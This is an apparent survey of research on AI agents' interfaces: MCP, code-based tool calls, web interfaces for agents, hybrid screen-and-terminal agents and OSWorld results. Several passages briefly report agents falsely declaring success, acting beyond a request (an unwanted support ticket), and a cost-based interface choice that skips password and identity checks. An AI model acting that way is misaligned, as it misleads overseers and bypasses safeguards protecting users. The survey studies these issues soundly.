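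Because discovery happens while the host is running, a company can add a tool to its server without any change to the host's code.

MCP standardises the messages but lets each server's author design the tools. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GitHub and GitLab, two services that store software projects. GitHub's tool for fetching a file might require the project's owner and name, while GitLab's requires a project number. A model can handle the difference by reading both definitions, but a program written for one tool won't work with the other.

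In December 2025, Anthropic transferred MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. MCP is therefore an open industry standard that no single company owns, though it did not come from a formal standards body.

Large companies now run MCP servers, including Google for its calendar and GitHub for software projects. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents in mid-2026 and found that five could use MCP, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The other two, Pi and Tau, are deliberately minimal and did not support it.

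### The cost of a long tool list

A model retains nothing between requests, so the harness has to resend the tool definitions with each one. GitHub's server offers 44 tools. If each definition took 200 tokens, the list would take 8,800, and an agent that made 20 requests would process 176,000 tokens of definitions. Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed, but the definitions still take up room in the prompt.

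An agent that uses the command line can send one tool definition, for the shell, and rely on what the model already knows about programs such as GitHub's `gh`. Practitioners have estimated that MCP uses about 3 to 35 times as many tokens as equivalent commands. Alier Forment and colleagues found these reports impossible to reproduce and ran their own comparison. The agent had to find a problem report on GitHub, apply a supplied fix on a separate branch, submit it for review and count the files in a folder. The researchers checked the project itself to see whether each step had happened.

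The result was inconclusive. In 13 paired comparisons, MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input tokens as the command line. Some agents also ignored the interface they were assigned, so a test that does not record their calls may be measuring a mixture of the two interfaces.

The choice of harness had a clearer effect. Pi and Tau completed every run at between a fifth and a twenty-eighth of the cost of the other five, even when no agent had an MCP server attached. Most of that difference must come from other material that the larger harnesses send and from the number of requests they make. The study covers a single task and ran many configurations only once, so the exact ratios may not hold for other work, but it does show that the figure of 35 is not a fixed property of MCP.

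A host can shorten the list of tool definitions by letting the model search a catalogue and load only the ones it needs. But this doesn't shorten the results that tools return, which can take up even more room.

### Calling tools from code

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and Anthropic both described a remedy for this in late 2025. The model writes a short program that calls the tools, and the harness runs it. Suppose an accountant wants to know which of 200 customers have overdue invoices, and the available tool, `get_invoices`, returns the records of one customer. With direct calls, the model must request all 200 sets of records and read every one. At 500 tokens each, they add 100,000 tokens to the history. With code, it can write this instead:

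```
for customer in customers:
    for invoice in get_invoices(customer):
        if invoice.overdue:
            print(customer, invoice.amount)
```

The program reads the records outside the prompt, and the model receives only the lines the program prints. The harness can also store the tool definitions as files, so the model opens only the ones its program needs.

Shell commands already work much the same way, because one line can search, filter and count. The largest Nemotron made 32% fewer calls on SWE-bench Verified when it had only bash, which may be partly because, as Fan and colleagues think, it combined several operations in each command. But the saving from code depends on the agent. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026), which limited coding agents to a tool for running code, found that Claude and Codex differed in cost even on the same type of task.

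The method also has drawbacks. Developers must run the program in an isolated environment where faulty or malicious code can do little harm. If the model misunderstands a tool, a loop can repeat the mistake 200 times before the model sees any result. For a single action, such as creating one calendar event, a direct call is simpler, and code saves almost nothing.

### Interfaces for agents on the web

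Lù and colleagues take the argument furthest for websites. They object to both ways agents usually read a page. A screenshot leaves out the contents of closed menus. The page's code includes them, but it also includes a lot that matters only for drawing the page, and it can exceed a million tokens. At $2 per million tokens, reading such a page 20 times during one task would cost about $40.

"Build the Web for Agents, Not Agents for the Web" proposes that websites add an Agentic Web Interface, separate from both the visible page and the API for programmers. The interface might send agents small versions of images, or make them queue at busy times so that they don't slow the site for human visitors. The site could require the user's confirmation before an agent deletes an account. Common actions would work the same way on every site, which the Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not guarantee.

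Lù and colleagues also argue that MCP handles changing pages badly. An agent that had fetched a list of shoes and wanted it sorted by price would have to request the whole list again. But a server's developer could avoid this by giving the list an identifier that later calls can use, so the lack of common actions is the stronger reason for a new interface. Lù and colleagues offer principles for such an interface and deliberately include no prototype.

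NLWeb, which Microsoft released as open-source software in 2025, is a more specific design. It lets a website answer questions in ordinary language and return structured data, and a site that uses it can also act as an MCP server. The survey *Agentic Web* (2025) describes NLWeb as encouraging publishers to build access points for agents, which would then have less need to extract information from pages. NLWeb is mainly for finding information. Researchers have compared it with MCP and ordinary web pages on shopping tasks.

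WebMCP, a proposal by engineers at Google and Microsoft, is designed for actions as well. A web page registers functions with the browser, each with a name, a description and a list of arguments, and an agent in the browser can call them. An online shop might offer functions to search its products and add items to the basket. The functions run in the user's open page, so the agent can use their existing login and the user can watch the page change. In early 2026, WebMCP was a community group draft at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web, and not a W3C standard. Google offered a preview in Chrome for developers to test.

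Perera (2025), an independent researcher, uses the same name for a different idea. His paper, *webMCP*, proposes adding a file to each page that lists its buttons and boxes and what they do. In his own tests, models used about two-thirds fewer tokens with the file than with the page's full code, and the quality of their answers was nearly the same. The test pages averaged about 1,400 to 3,200 tokens, but he estimates that real ones have 10,000 to 100,000, so the saving on real sites could be quite different. *Building the Web for Agents* (2025) describes VOIX, another research framework in which developers declare a site's actions for agents.

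| Design | Form | Status |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Protocol between agents and services | Open industry standard in wide use |
| NLWeb | Software that lets a site answer questions | Released, but not a formal standard |
| WebMCP | Functions that a page offers through the browser | Draft with a test version in early 2026 |
| Perera's webMCP | File that lists a page's controls | Individual proposal with a test version |
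| VOIX | Declarations of a site's actions | Research framework |
| Agentic Web Interface | Principles for a future interface | Position paper without a prototype |

### Functions that nobody exposed

The main objection to custom tools is that an agent cannot call a function that nobody exposed. Zhang and colleagues point out that such gaps are common in mobile apps, because the makers often restrict outside access to keep control of their systems. Lù and colleagues accept the objection for existing web APIs, which offer far fewer actions than the pages people see. For example, an API may not let an agent sort a list of products. Adding the missing actions would take developers considerable work, and only agents would benefit.

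Supporters reply that today's gaps exist because programmers wrote the APIs for other purposes, and that a company that thought of agents as users would offer more through its APIs. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) argues for redesigning software so that machines can call its functions directly, and describes interfaces like SWE-agent's as a transitional step. Lù and colleagues add that website owners have a reason to cooperate, because agents that load full pages strain their servers. Coding agents could also help build the new interfaces.

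Another reply is that some limits are desirable. An agent cannot delete an account by mistake if it has no tool for doing so and no other access to the account. Lù and colleagues suggest that a site could let agents do more than its current API allows but less than a human visitor can.

When a program has only a graphical interface, engineers can write a wrapper function that operates it for the model. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an accounting program in which a user must click through several windows to produce a report. A wrapper could offer this as `GenerateReport(startDate, endDate)` and perform the clicks. The model gets a simple tool, but a redesign of the windows can break it, and engineers have to build a wrapper for each task.

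The replies are most convincing for companies such as Google and GitHub, which have many users with agents and plenty of engineers, and less convincing for the many small sites and old programs. Perera writes that most websites would earn nothing directly from supporting agents and that small ones lack the engineers to build an API. His own proposal needs less work, but each owner would still have to add the file and keep it accurate. Agents will have to use the screen for these sites and programs until their owners add support or outsiders find a way to write tools for them.

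## The case for combining screens, commands and custom tools

The accounting wrapper already mixes the two approaches, because the model calls a tool that clicks through the windows. Zhang and colleagues count such wrappers as one way API agents and GUI agents are converging. Supporters of hybrid agents go further, arguing that an agent can choose between the screen and text interfaces at each step of a task, so nobody has to pick one for the whole job.

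An orchestrator chooses between APIs and the screen for the agents it directs. Zhang and colleagues describe a bank that automates its loan approvals. The orchestrator checks the applicant's credit score through an API and then has to update the customer's record. If the record system has no API for this, a GUI agent opens the system and fills in the form. UFO, a Microsoft agent for Windows, similarly uses an application's own API where there is one and otherwise operates the screen. Low-code platforms let office staff build similar combinations by dragging blocks into a flowchart.

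An orchestrator needs complicated logic to choose well between the screen and the API while a task is running. Zhang and colleagues still recommend a hybrid wherever an API covers only part of the work, partly because developers can move steps from the screen to the API as it gains new functions.

### Early results on websites and desktops

*Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested a hybrid agent on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working copies of websites. At every step, the hybrid could run code, take a browsing action or ask the user a question. The paper compared it with a browsing agent, which read each page's accessibility tree and clicked on elements, and an API agent, which wrote short Python programs.

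The browsing agent completed 14.8% of the tasks, the API agent 29.2% and the hybrid 38.9%. One task was to count the changes one programmer had made to a software project. The browsing agent scrolled through a long list of other people's changes, used up its 15 steps and answered zero. The API agent solved it with three lines of code.

The API agent did better on sites with good APIs. The copy of GitLab offered 988 API functions, and the shopping sites had 556, though none for adding an item to a wish list. The copy of Reddit had only 31, with no documentation and no way to search posts. The researchers had GPT-4o write the missing documentation and added some functions themselves. The scores of the API agent and the hybrid therefore depend partly on human work that computer-use agents are supposed to make unnecessary.

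In *ComputerRL*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave most of that work to a language model. People supply example tasks for an application, and the model works out which functions the tasks need, writes the code, tests it and corrects what fails. The researchers produced 103 functions this way for six desktop programs, including Chrome and the LibreOffice spreadsheet. The agent can call these functions or use ordinary clicks and keystrokes. To keep the prompt short, the harness shows the agent only the functions for the program it is using.

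They then ran GPT-4o on OSWorld with and without the functions:

| Type of task | Screen only | Screen and APIs |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 41.7% | 52.6% |
| Office programs | 6.2% | 27.9% |
| Everyday programs | 12.3% | 25.7% |
| Professional programs | 14.3% | 41.6% |
| Workflows across several programs | 7.5% | 10.8% |
| All tasks | 11.2% | 26.2% |

The functions helped a great deal within a single program but very little when a task spanned several programs. This is a problem for the hybrid case, because an agent would seem to benefit most from a choice of interfaces when moving between programs. GPT-4o was also poor at operating a screen, which left a lot of room for the functions to improve its results.

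Lai and colleagues then trained small models to use both kinds of action. Their best model, with nine billion parameters, solved 48.9% of OSWorld tasks, compared with the 42.9% they list for OpenAI's agent. It needed at most a third as many steps as the strongest competitors. But the comparison of interfaces used GPT-4o without this training, so we can't tell from it how much of the 48.9% came from the functions. By May 2026, the best screen agents were solving about 78% of OSWorld-Verified, the corrected version of the benchmark.

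### Reading the program's state before the screen

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Salesforce, tested the hybrid idea with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. It starts from the fact that a desktop task changes a program's state (its files, databases and settings), which a screenshot shows incompletely. For example, a spreadsheet cell that displays 1,240 may contain the number itself or a formula that adds up the cells above it.

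In symbols, let *f*(*s*) be the screenshot that a computer in state *s* produces. Two different states can produce the same picture:

*f*(*s*) = *f*(*s*′), although *s* ≠ *s*′

If the user asked for a formula, only one of the two states is a success, and no model can tell which one it is from this picture. A short program can open the file and read the cell's exact contents.

The argument is sound for a single screenshot, but an agent can click the cell to display the formula and then take another. Yang, Jian and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that using the screen usually takes several extra steps, each of which could go wrong. They also accept that reading files gives no advantage when appearance is what matters, as in laying out a page or editing a photograph.

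The StateAct agent has a main model that works with bash, Python and a file editor, without a mouse. It looks for where an application stores its data and changes the data there. It can pass browser work to a second agent that reads the structure of web pages. It gives work to a third agent, which operates the screen, only if it has found no other way to reach the data or if the work consists of something like dragging an object across a canvas. When the main model marks the task as finished, a separate checker inspects the saved result. The checker receives the user's instruction but not the main model's account of what it did, so that account cannot mislead it.

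The test was OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor to OSWorld with 108 long tasks. The researchers also removed parts of the design to see which ones mattered.

| Setup with Claude Opus 4.8 | Tasks completed | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots, mouse and keyboard | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| StateAct | 26.9% | 61.6% |
| … without the checker | 23.1% | 57.5% |
| … without its plan and history management | 21.3% | 58.7% |
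| … with the screen given to the main model | 18.5% | 51.3% |
| Bash only | 15.7% | 45.9% |

StateAct completed about seven more tasks than the screen agent, at roughly $7.80 per task compared with $72. It used the screen in only 28 of the 108 tasks, but the quality of its screen agent still mattered. When the researchers replaced that agent with a smaller, much weaker one, StateAct's average score fell from 61.6% to 43.2%, below that of Claude working from screenshots alone.

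The bash-only version lacked the checker and the helper agents as well as the screen, so it is unclear how much of its drop in performance came from losing the screen. More surprisingly, the main model with its own screen had direct access to both interfaces, as a hybrid agent is supposed to, and did worse than the agent with only a screen. StateAct's success therefore supports combining interfaces in a fixed order, with the screen last, more than it supports leaving each choice of interface to the model.

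The advantage also varied by benchmark. On OSWorld-Verified, where tasks are shorter, StateAct completed 78.4% of them, about the same as the screen agent's 77.3%. Yang, Jian and colleagues conclude that reading state helps mainly on long tasks. Yet on two sets of phone tasks, which they treat as shorter, StateAct scored 13 and 19 points higher than Claude alone, so task length can't fully explain the advantage.

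Most of the remaining failures had little to do with interfaces. Of the 79 tasks that StateAct did not fully complete, the researchers attribute 38 to faulty reasoning, such as a wrong value or a misread instruction. The checker approved 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. It could detect a missing or unsaved file, but when an instruction was easy to misread, it tended to make the same mistake as the agent.

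### Whether a terminal is enough

Developers might leave the screen out if it is so rarely needed. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) argue in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* that an agent with a terminal and file storage should be the starting point for office work wherever the software has a good API. Like Aggarwal and Welleck, they cite Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson", but they take it as support for the terminal.

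The researchers work at ServiceNow, which makes software that companies use to manage IT requests and other internal services. They assembled 729 tasks on ServiceNow, GitLab and the business management program ERPNext, and checked each outcome in the live system. A terminal agent wrote its own API requests. A web agent operated a browser, using both accessibility trees and screenshots. A tool agent could use only the functions of an existing MCP server for each platform.

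| Model | Tool agent | Web agent | Terminal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% ($0.51) | 72.2% ($3.29) | 72.7% ($0.56) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% ($0.58) | 79.9% ($3.97) | 78.7% ($1.22) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8% ($0.23) | 73.4% ($0.43) | 73.5% ($0.19) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% ($0.11) | 68.9% ($0.69) | 77.5% ($0.09) |

The figures in brackets are the average cost per task. For three of the four models, the terminal and the browser were about equally successful, so the terminal's main advantage was its lower cost. Browsing had also improved since *Beyond Browsing*. On GitLab tasks adapted from WebArena, the web agents scored between 81% and 85%, slightly higher than the terminal agents with every model, even though GitLab has an extensive API.

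The tool agents did badly because their tools left out necessary functions. One agent, asked to order an iPad, found it in the catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it created a support ticket instead. The terminal agent made several faulty requests for the same order, read the error messages and eventually succeeded. The number of tools didn't predict how well the tool agents did. ServiceNow's MCP server had 83 specialised tools, and the agents solved at most 18.5% of its tasks. ERPNext's server had seven general tools for reading and changing any type of record, and the agents solved between 56% and about 69% of its tasks, depending on the model.

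When Bechard and colleagues gave a tool agent one general function for making API requests, it performed almost as well as the terminal agent. Most of the terminal agent's advantage over the tool agents therefore came from access to the whole API. The experiment is evidence against narrow sets of tools, but weaker evidence about tools that a company has designed carefully for its own tasks.

"Suffice" is also a little too strong for the results, because some jobs defeated the terminal agents or made them take a long way round:

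- **Acting as another user.** A ServiceNow administrator can temporarily take on a colleague's identity. The terminal agent sent what looked like the right request and received a reply reporting success, but nothing had changed, because the feature depends on data stored in the browser. It failed all ten of these tasks. The web agent needed two clicks.
- **Reading charts.** In 40 tasks, the answer was a figure on a dashboard. The terminal agent had to recalculate it from the underlying records, and rounding could make its answer differ from the one on the screen. The web agent could simply look, but was no more accurate.
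- **Building workflows.** ServiceNow has a visual editor for automatic procedures, such as a daily email about urgent problems. Its public API doesn't offer this function, so a terminal agent has no reliable way to do the job. The benchmark included no tasks of this kind.

Most of the tasks needed only a few API requests to one system. Bechard and colleagues expect the result to extend to more complex work but have not shown that it does.

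Desktop programs are a harder test, since many have no API as complete as ServiceNow's. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (May 2026) tested two coding agents on OSWorld-Verified without giving them any special method for controlling the screen. Codex with GPT-5.5 completed 54.0% of the tasks and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 completed 49.9%. The same models scored 78.7% and 78.0% as computer-use agents.

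So about half of a benchmark designed for screens did not require one. An audit of the results raised the coding agents' scores to 71.8% and 68.5%. Only the coding agents have audited scores, so the remaining gap of seven to ten points compares audited scores with unaudited ones. Even with the higher scores, the command line did not fully replace the screen on these desktop tasks, whereas the terminal matched the browser on Bechard and colleagues' three platforms.

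### How an agent should choose

Bechard and colleagues recommend starting with the terminal and using the browser only for the kinds of task that need it. Anthropic had promoted screen control in 2024 as a way to avoid building special tools, but it adopted a similar order when it gave Claude control of users' desktops in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic lets Claude take control of your desktop*, Claude first tries its existing connections to services such as Slack and calendars, and takes over the screen only when it has no other interface for the job.

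A little arithmetic shows why this order is attractive. Suppose that an attempt through a text interface costs *c*ₜ and succeeds with probability *p*, that doing the task on the screen costs *c*ₛ, and that the agent turns to the screen whenever the first attempt fails. The average cost is then

*c*ₜ + (1 − *p*)*c*ₛ

which is less than *c*ₛ whenever *p* is greater than *c*ₜ/*c*ₛ. On ServiceNow, Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent an average of $0.78 per task in the terminal and $4.49 in the browser. At those prices, trying the terminal first would pay if it worked more than about 17% of the time.

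The calculation assumes that the agent knows when an attempt has failed and that a failed attempt does no harm, but neither is guaranteed. The request to act as another user failed but returned a success message, so an agent that trusted the message would never have tried the browser. The agent that could not order an iPad left behind an unwanted support ticket, which switching to the screen would not have removed.

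An agent that can choose its interface can avoid a bad first attempt, but only if it chooses well. Bechard and colleagues also tested agents that had both a terminal and a browser. On ServiceNow, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 55 tasks only with the terminal and 51 only with the browser. An agent that always picked the right interface would have solved 89.1% of the 330 tasks. Some of the difference between interfaces is probably luck, since two runs of the same agent can also solve different tasks. The agent with both interfaces solved 72.1%, no better than the agents with only one, and cost nearly four times as much as the terminal agent.

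Its instructions were to prefer the terminal for work with data, yet 82% of its actions used the browser. To filter a list of records, it made 30 to 50 browser calls and often ran out of turns, while the terminal agent needed only a few requests. Claude Opus 4.6 chose better between the two, and its hybrid agent solved 83.0% of the ServiceNow tasks, compared with 79.1% for the terminal agent and 77.6% for the browser agent. The hybrid solved 13 more tasks than the terminal agent and cost about a third more, though its lead could still be partly chance.

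The opposite mistake also occurs. In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people set their own tasks, watched recordings of two anonymous agents at work and judged the results. CoAct-1, which can write code as well as use the screen, had completed 60.1% of OSWorld-Verified, but users judged only 41.8% of its attempts correct. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 43.9% on the same benchmark, according to Lai and colleagues, and users judged 52.0% of its attempts correct.

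Wang and colleagues found that CoAct-1 often wrote code for jobs that a few clicks would have done better, and that its mistakes then did not appear on the screen. CoAct-1 received only 110 votes, so its score is imprecise, and people watching a recording may have undervalued work they could not see. Still, a preference for code may not suit people's looser requests, even when it improves benchmark scores.

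A rule that selects an interface only by success and cost can also bypass a safeguard. Lù and colleagues note that a website may ask for a password or a second proof of identity before a sensitive action, while an agent with a powerful API key can perform the same action without either check. The rule would favor the API because it skips those checks. Developers therefore have to decide which actions an agent may take through each interface before they let it choose the cheapest one.

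Finally, the two interfaces may show different versions of the same data. Suppose that a spreadsheet is open in a window and the agent corrects a figure in the file with a script:

1. The spreadsheet program loaded the file into memory when it opened it, and the window displays that copy.
2. The script changes the file on the disk. The window still shows the old figure.
3. The agent returns to the window, makes another change there and clicks Save.
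4. The program writes its own copy to the disk, and the corrected figure is lost.

Some programs offer to reload an open file when a script changes it, but an agent cannot count on this. A script can also read an outdated file because the latest changes in the program haven't been saved. An agent should therefore save and close the file before running the script, then reopen it afterwards. A rule that compares interfaces one step at a time leaves out these extra actions.

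StateAct made a related mistake in a task to import 14 events into a calendar. The file in the Downloads folder contained all 14, but the calendar's storage contained only eight. The checker caught the error because it looked in the calendar's storage; checking the downloaded file would have missed it.

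## How reliably models now operate a screen

A hybrid agent that uses the screen only as a last resort still has to operate it well. StateAct, for example, scored lower with a weaker screen agent. The argument for fitting models to existing software depends even more on this skill, because the same ability to look and click would have to work in almost any program.

### From numbered boxes to coordinates

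Before late 2024, a language model could often work out the next step on a screen but not locate the control it needed. Aggarwal and Welleck describe two workarounds. Developers could draw numbered boxes around the controls or add a separate grounding model. In the second approach, the language model would describe the control, for example as "the Save button in the toolbar", and the grounding model would find it in the screenshot and return its coordinates.

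Adding a separate grounding model could raise scores substantially. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the benchmark's official results, lists OpenAI's o3 at 23.0% in July 2025 and o3 with the grounding model Jedi-7B at 51.0%. Other parts of the setup may also have differed, but o3 evidently understood many tasks that it could not carry out when it had to give the coordinates itself.

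Both methods have weaknesses. If the language model writes "the Delete button" and the page has six of them, the grounding model has to guess. Numbered boxes can cover neighbouring controls, and a harness that takes the boxes from the accessibility tree cannot number a control if the tree omits its position. In *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of professional programs, GPT-5 completed 28.9% of basic operations from plain screenshots, 36.4% with numbered boxes and 45.1% with screenshots and the accessibility tree. On longer tasks, the boxes helped more than the tree.

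Developers then trained language models to write coordinates as ordinary text, as Claude has done since October 2024. Training examples are easy to produce without hand labeling, because software can report the name and position of each element on the screen, and a program can pair that information with a screenshot. This training let one model both plan actions and locate their targets on the screen. In October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 62.9% of OSWorld-Verified without a separate grounding model, well above what o3 had achieved with one three months earlier.

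A model that can point accurately still has to learn from whole tasks where each button leads and what to do when a click has no effect.

### Practice in generated software

In reinforcement learning, a model has to attempt the same task many times so that training can make the actions in its successful attempts more likely. Microsoft Research's *Echoverse* (2026) points out that every attempt in a real email or bank account would change that account, and that developers could not reset it before the next attempt. Developers therefore need a copy of the software, with realistic data and a way to check the result.

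Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything*, estimate that preparing one program for agent tasks by hand often takes weeks of expert work, so they gave the job to coding agents. One agent installs a program, loads real data into it and takes screenshots as evidence that it works. A second agent checks the evidence, because the first often declared success when the program was still on a setup screen or contained placeholder data. The researchers prepared 200 programs and over 12,000 tasks this way. In one task, an agent must add up the length of a company's flights in October. The verifier has the correct answer, 135 minutes, because the setup files contain the flight times, but the agent has to find it in the program.

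This study trained a model by imitation, although researchers use the word "gym" for reinforcement learning environments. Aggarwal and colleagues had a larger model, Kimi K2.5, attempt the tasks, then trained a two-billion-parameter model on the successful attempts. The smaller model's average score, with partial credit, rose from 12.7 to 22.5 out of 100.

The researchers also trained versions of the model on only a quarter or a half of the programs. These versions achieved 65–87% of the gain from training on all 200 when tested on programs they had practised, but only 22–27% on the others. Some of the skill therefore carried over to other software, as it did in Anthropic's early training on a few simple programs. A larger model might generalise better than one this small.

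Echoverse shows a similar pattern with a model of nine billion parameters. Microsoft built ten imitations of common services, including email, banking and health records, and two collections of awkward interface controls. A verifier checks the application's database to confirm that the agent completed its task. If an agent reports that it closed a support ticket, for example, the ticket's record must have changed. The smaller model learned from GPT-5.4's correct solutions to tasks in these applications. Its average score on tasks in the same applications rose from 36.5% to 67.1%, compared with 80.7% for GPT-5.4. On two benchmarks of live websites, it gained only 5.0 and 2.9 points.

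Microsoft Research attributes the small gains to a difference in tasks, since the live benchmarks mostly involve reading public pages, whereas the practice applications involve changing records behind a login. When the researchers added a simulated code-hosting service to the training, the score on the real GitHub rose from 58.5% to 63.4%. They also report that reinforcement learning with the same verifiers improved the agent beyond what imitation learning achieved and let it finish in fewer steps.

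The quality of the copy mattered too. After training on a shallow imitation of a recipe site, with short, unconnected tasks, the model's score on the real site fell from 80% to 75%. Training on a deeper imitation, in which early choices affected later steps, raised it to 85%. Practice on a single kind of control transferred fairly well. After the model learned to use several types of date picker, the small calendars on booking sites, its success with unfamiliar types rose from 34% to 54%.

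*SoftwareGym* (2026) reports a larger transfer. Its researchers generated desktop programs and trained a model on them without using any of OSWorld's applications, and its OSWorld score rose from 41.4% to 57.0%. But these are Pass@3 scores, which count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. If each attempt has probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is

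1 − (1 − *p*)³

If all the tasks were equally hard, a score of 57% would need a single-attempt success rate, *p*, of only about 25%. If the model instead solved some tasks every time and the rest never, *p* would average 57%. The average success rate for a single attempt therefore lies between 25% and 57%, and most users give an agent only one attempt.

### OSWorld scores and the human baseline

In October 2024, Claude scored 14.9% on the original OSWorld, while Anthropic put people at 70–75%. The table shows how the best score later rose on OSWorld-Verified, counting only single models without extra tools for running code or reading the accessibility tree.

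| Date | Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
| April 2026 | Holo3, from H Company | 80.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

In about a year, the best model's success rate rose from 44% to 86% of tasks. An agent that could also run code completed 90.2%. Yutori last updated its copy on 7 August 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

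The best models now score well above the range that Anthropic gave for people. But that range comes from the original tasks, and people might also do better on the corrected ones. The tasks are also short. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that a person needs about two minutes for the median task, and the average task involves only 1.35 applications or services.

Part of the score has little to do with operating a screen, since the coding agents in *Towards Universal Digital Agents* could do about half of the corrected tasks without special screen controls. Even an agent with only a mouse and keyboard can open a terminal and type commands.

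An average also doesn't show how consistent a model is. Claude Fable 5 might solve the same 86% of tasks every time, or it might have an 86% chance on each one. The difference matters a lot to someone who gives an agent the same job every morning, but the published result comes from a single run, so it can't distinguish the two. Scores also depend on the setup. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% in the *OSWorld 2.0* paper and 77.3% in StateAct's tests, so a lead of a few points is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

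### Errors over many steps

The calculation for the ten calendar actions applies to tasks of any length. If each step is right with probability *s*, independently of the others, and the agent never repairs an error, the chance of getting through *n* steps is

*P* = *s*ⁿ

| Chance that each step is right | 10 steps | 50 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 74% |

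An agent that makes one mistake every hundred steps looks dependable in a short demonstration but fails almost all 300-step tasks. To complete 90% of those tasks, it could make only about one mistake every 3,000 steps.

Recovery changes this a lot. If an error occurs with probability *e* at each step, and the agent notices and repairs a fraction *r* of its errors, then

*P* = (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

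An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps completes 61% of 50-step tasks if it repairs none of its errors, 78% if it repairs half, and 95% if it repairs nine out of ten. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none also completes 95%. Developers can therefore make a model more reliable by teaching it to check its work, even if it clicks no more accurately.

The formula leaves out the extra steps that repairs take. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of OSWorld-Verified tasks with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Some tasks need more than 15 steps, but a tight limit also leaves no room to correct a mistake. The formula also assumes the agent can undo its errors, but it can't unsend an email.

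Agents are still poor at noticing their own mistakes. Aggarwal and colleagues found that in failed runs on their tasks, Gemini 3 Flash spent 78% of its steps retrying actions that had not worked, compared with 39% in successful runs. It checked its work in 91% of successful runs and 70% of failed ones. This does not prove that checking caused the success, since an agent that gets stuck may never have work to check.

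The researchers therefore tried adding a separate auditor on 200 especially long tasks, one for each program. When Gemini 3 Flash marked a task as finished, the auditor reviewed the screenshots without seeing the model's reasoning and sent the model back to work if something was missing. This raised the completion rate from 11.5% to 14.0% (23 tasks to 28), a much smaller gain than repairing nine errors in ten would bring. Like StateAct's checker, an auditor may also misread the task in the same way as the agent.

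In *ProSoftArena*, GPT-5 completed 26.7% of a set of code-editor tasks by itself and 73.3% when an expert could take over. The expert stepped in about three times per task, for 48 seconds in total. When GPT-5 had to ask for help, it asked about once every three tasks and completed 33.3%. It could often finish a task after a correction but seldom detected that it needed one.

### OSWorld 2.0

The tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to follow a written guide, find receipts in an email account, match them to charges on a bank's website and take the employee's details from an old report. A new email can arrive during the work and change what the claim should contain.

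The verifier checks an average of 27 points per task and reports two scores. *RSIAgent* (2026), which also uses the benchmark, defines the partial score as the share of available credit an agent earns on each task, averaged over all tasks, and the binary score as the share of tasks on which it earns full credit. An agent that missed one of 27 equal points on every task would have a partial score of 96% and a binary score of zero.

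The table sets both scores beside the older benchmark for five models. On *OSWorld 2.0*, each of them took one action per response.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, tasks completed | OSWorld 2.0, partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | 18.5% | 49.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | 4.6% | 22.3% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 73.3% | 2.8% | 21.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 4.6% | 22.1% |
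| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 8.3% | 41.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest of the five models on the older benchmark, where tasks are short and scores are high. On long tasks, however, it earned nearly twice as much partial credit as the three models ranked just above it. When allowed to request several actions at once, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the long tasks, the best result in the paper.

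OpenAI's figure of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra is a partial score, so it is comparable to the partial score of 54.8% that Claude Opus 4.8 earned in its best setup, not to the 20.6% of tasks that Claude completed. Even the partial scores are comparable only if both models were given the same tasks. *RSIAgent*, for instance, reports results on a subset of 82 tasks from a later release of the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra may well be much better at long tasks, but a partial score doesn't show how many it finished.

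Completion rates fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. They completed fewer than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none that take longer.

The formula for independent errors roughly predicts the size of this drop, but not the differences between models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on tasks of about 30 steps, which implies that it got about 99.4% of steps right. It averaged 190 steps on *OSWorld 2.0*, so the formula predicts that it would complete 32% of those tasks, but it completed 18.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 78.0% on the older benchmark and averaged 318 steps on the new one. The formula predicts that it would complete 7% of the new tasks, but it completed 13.9%.

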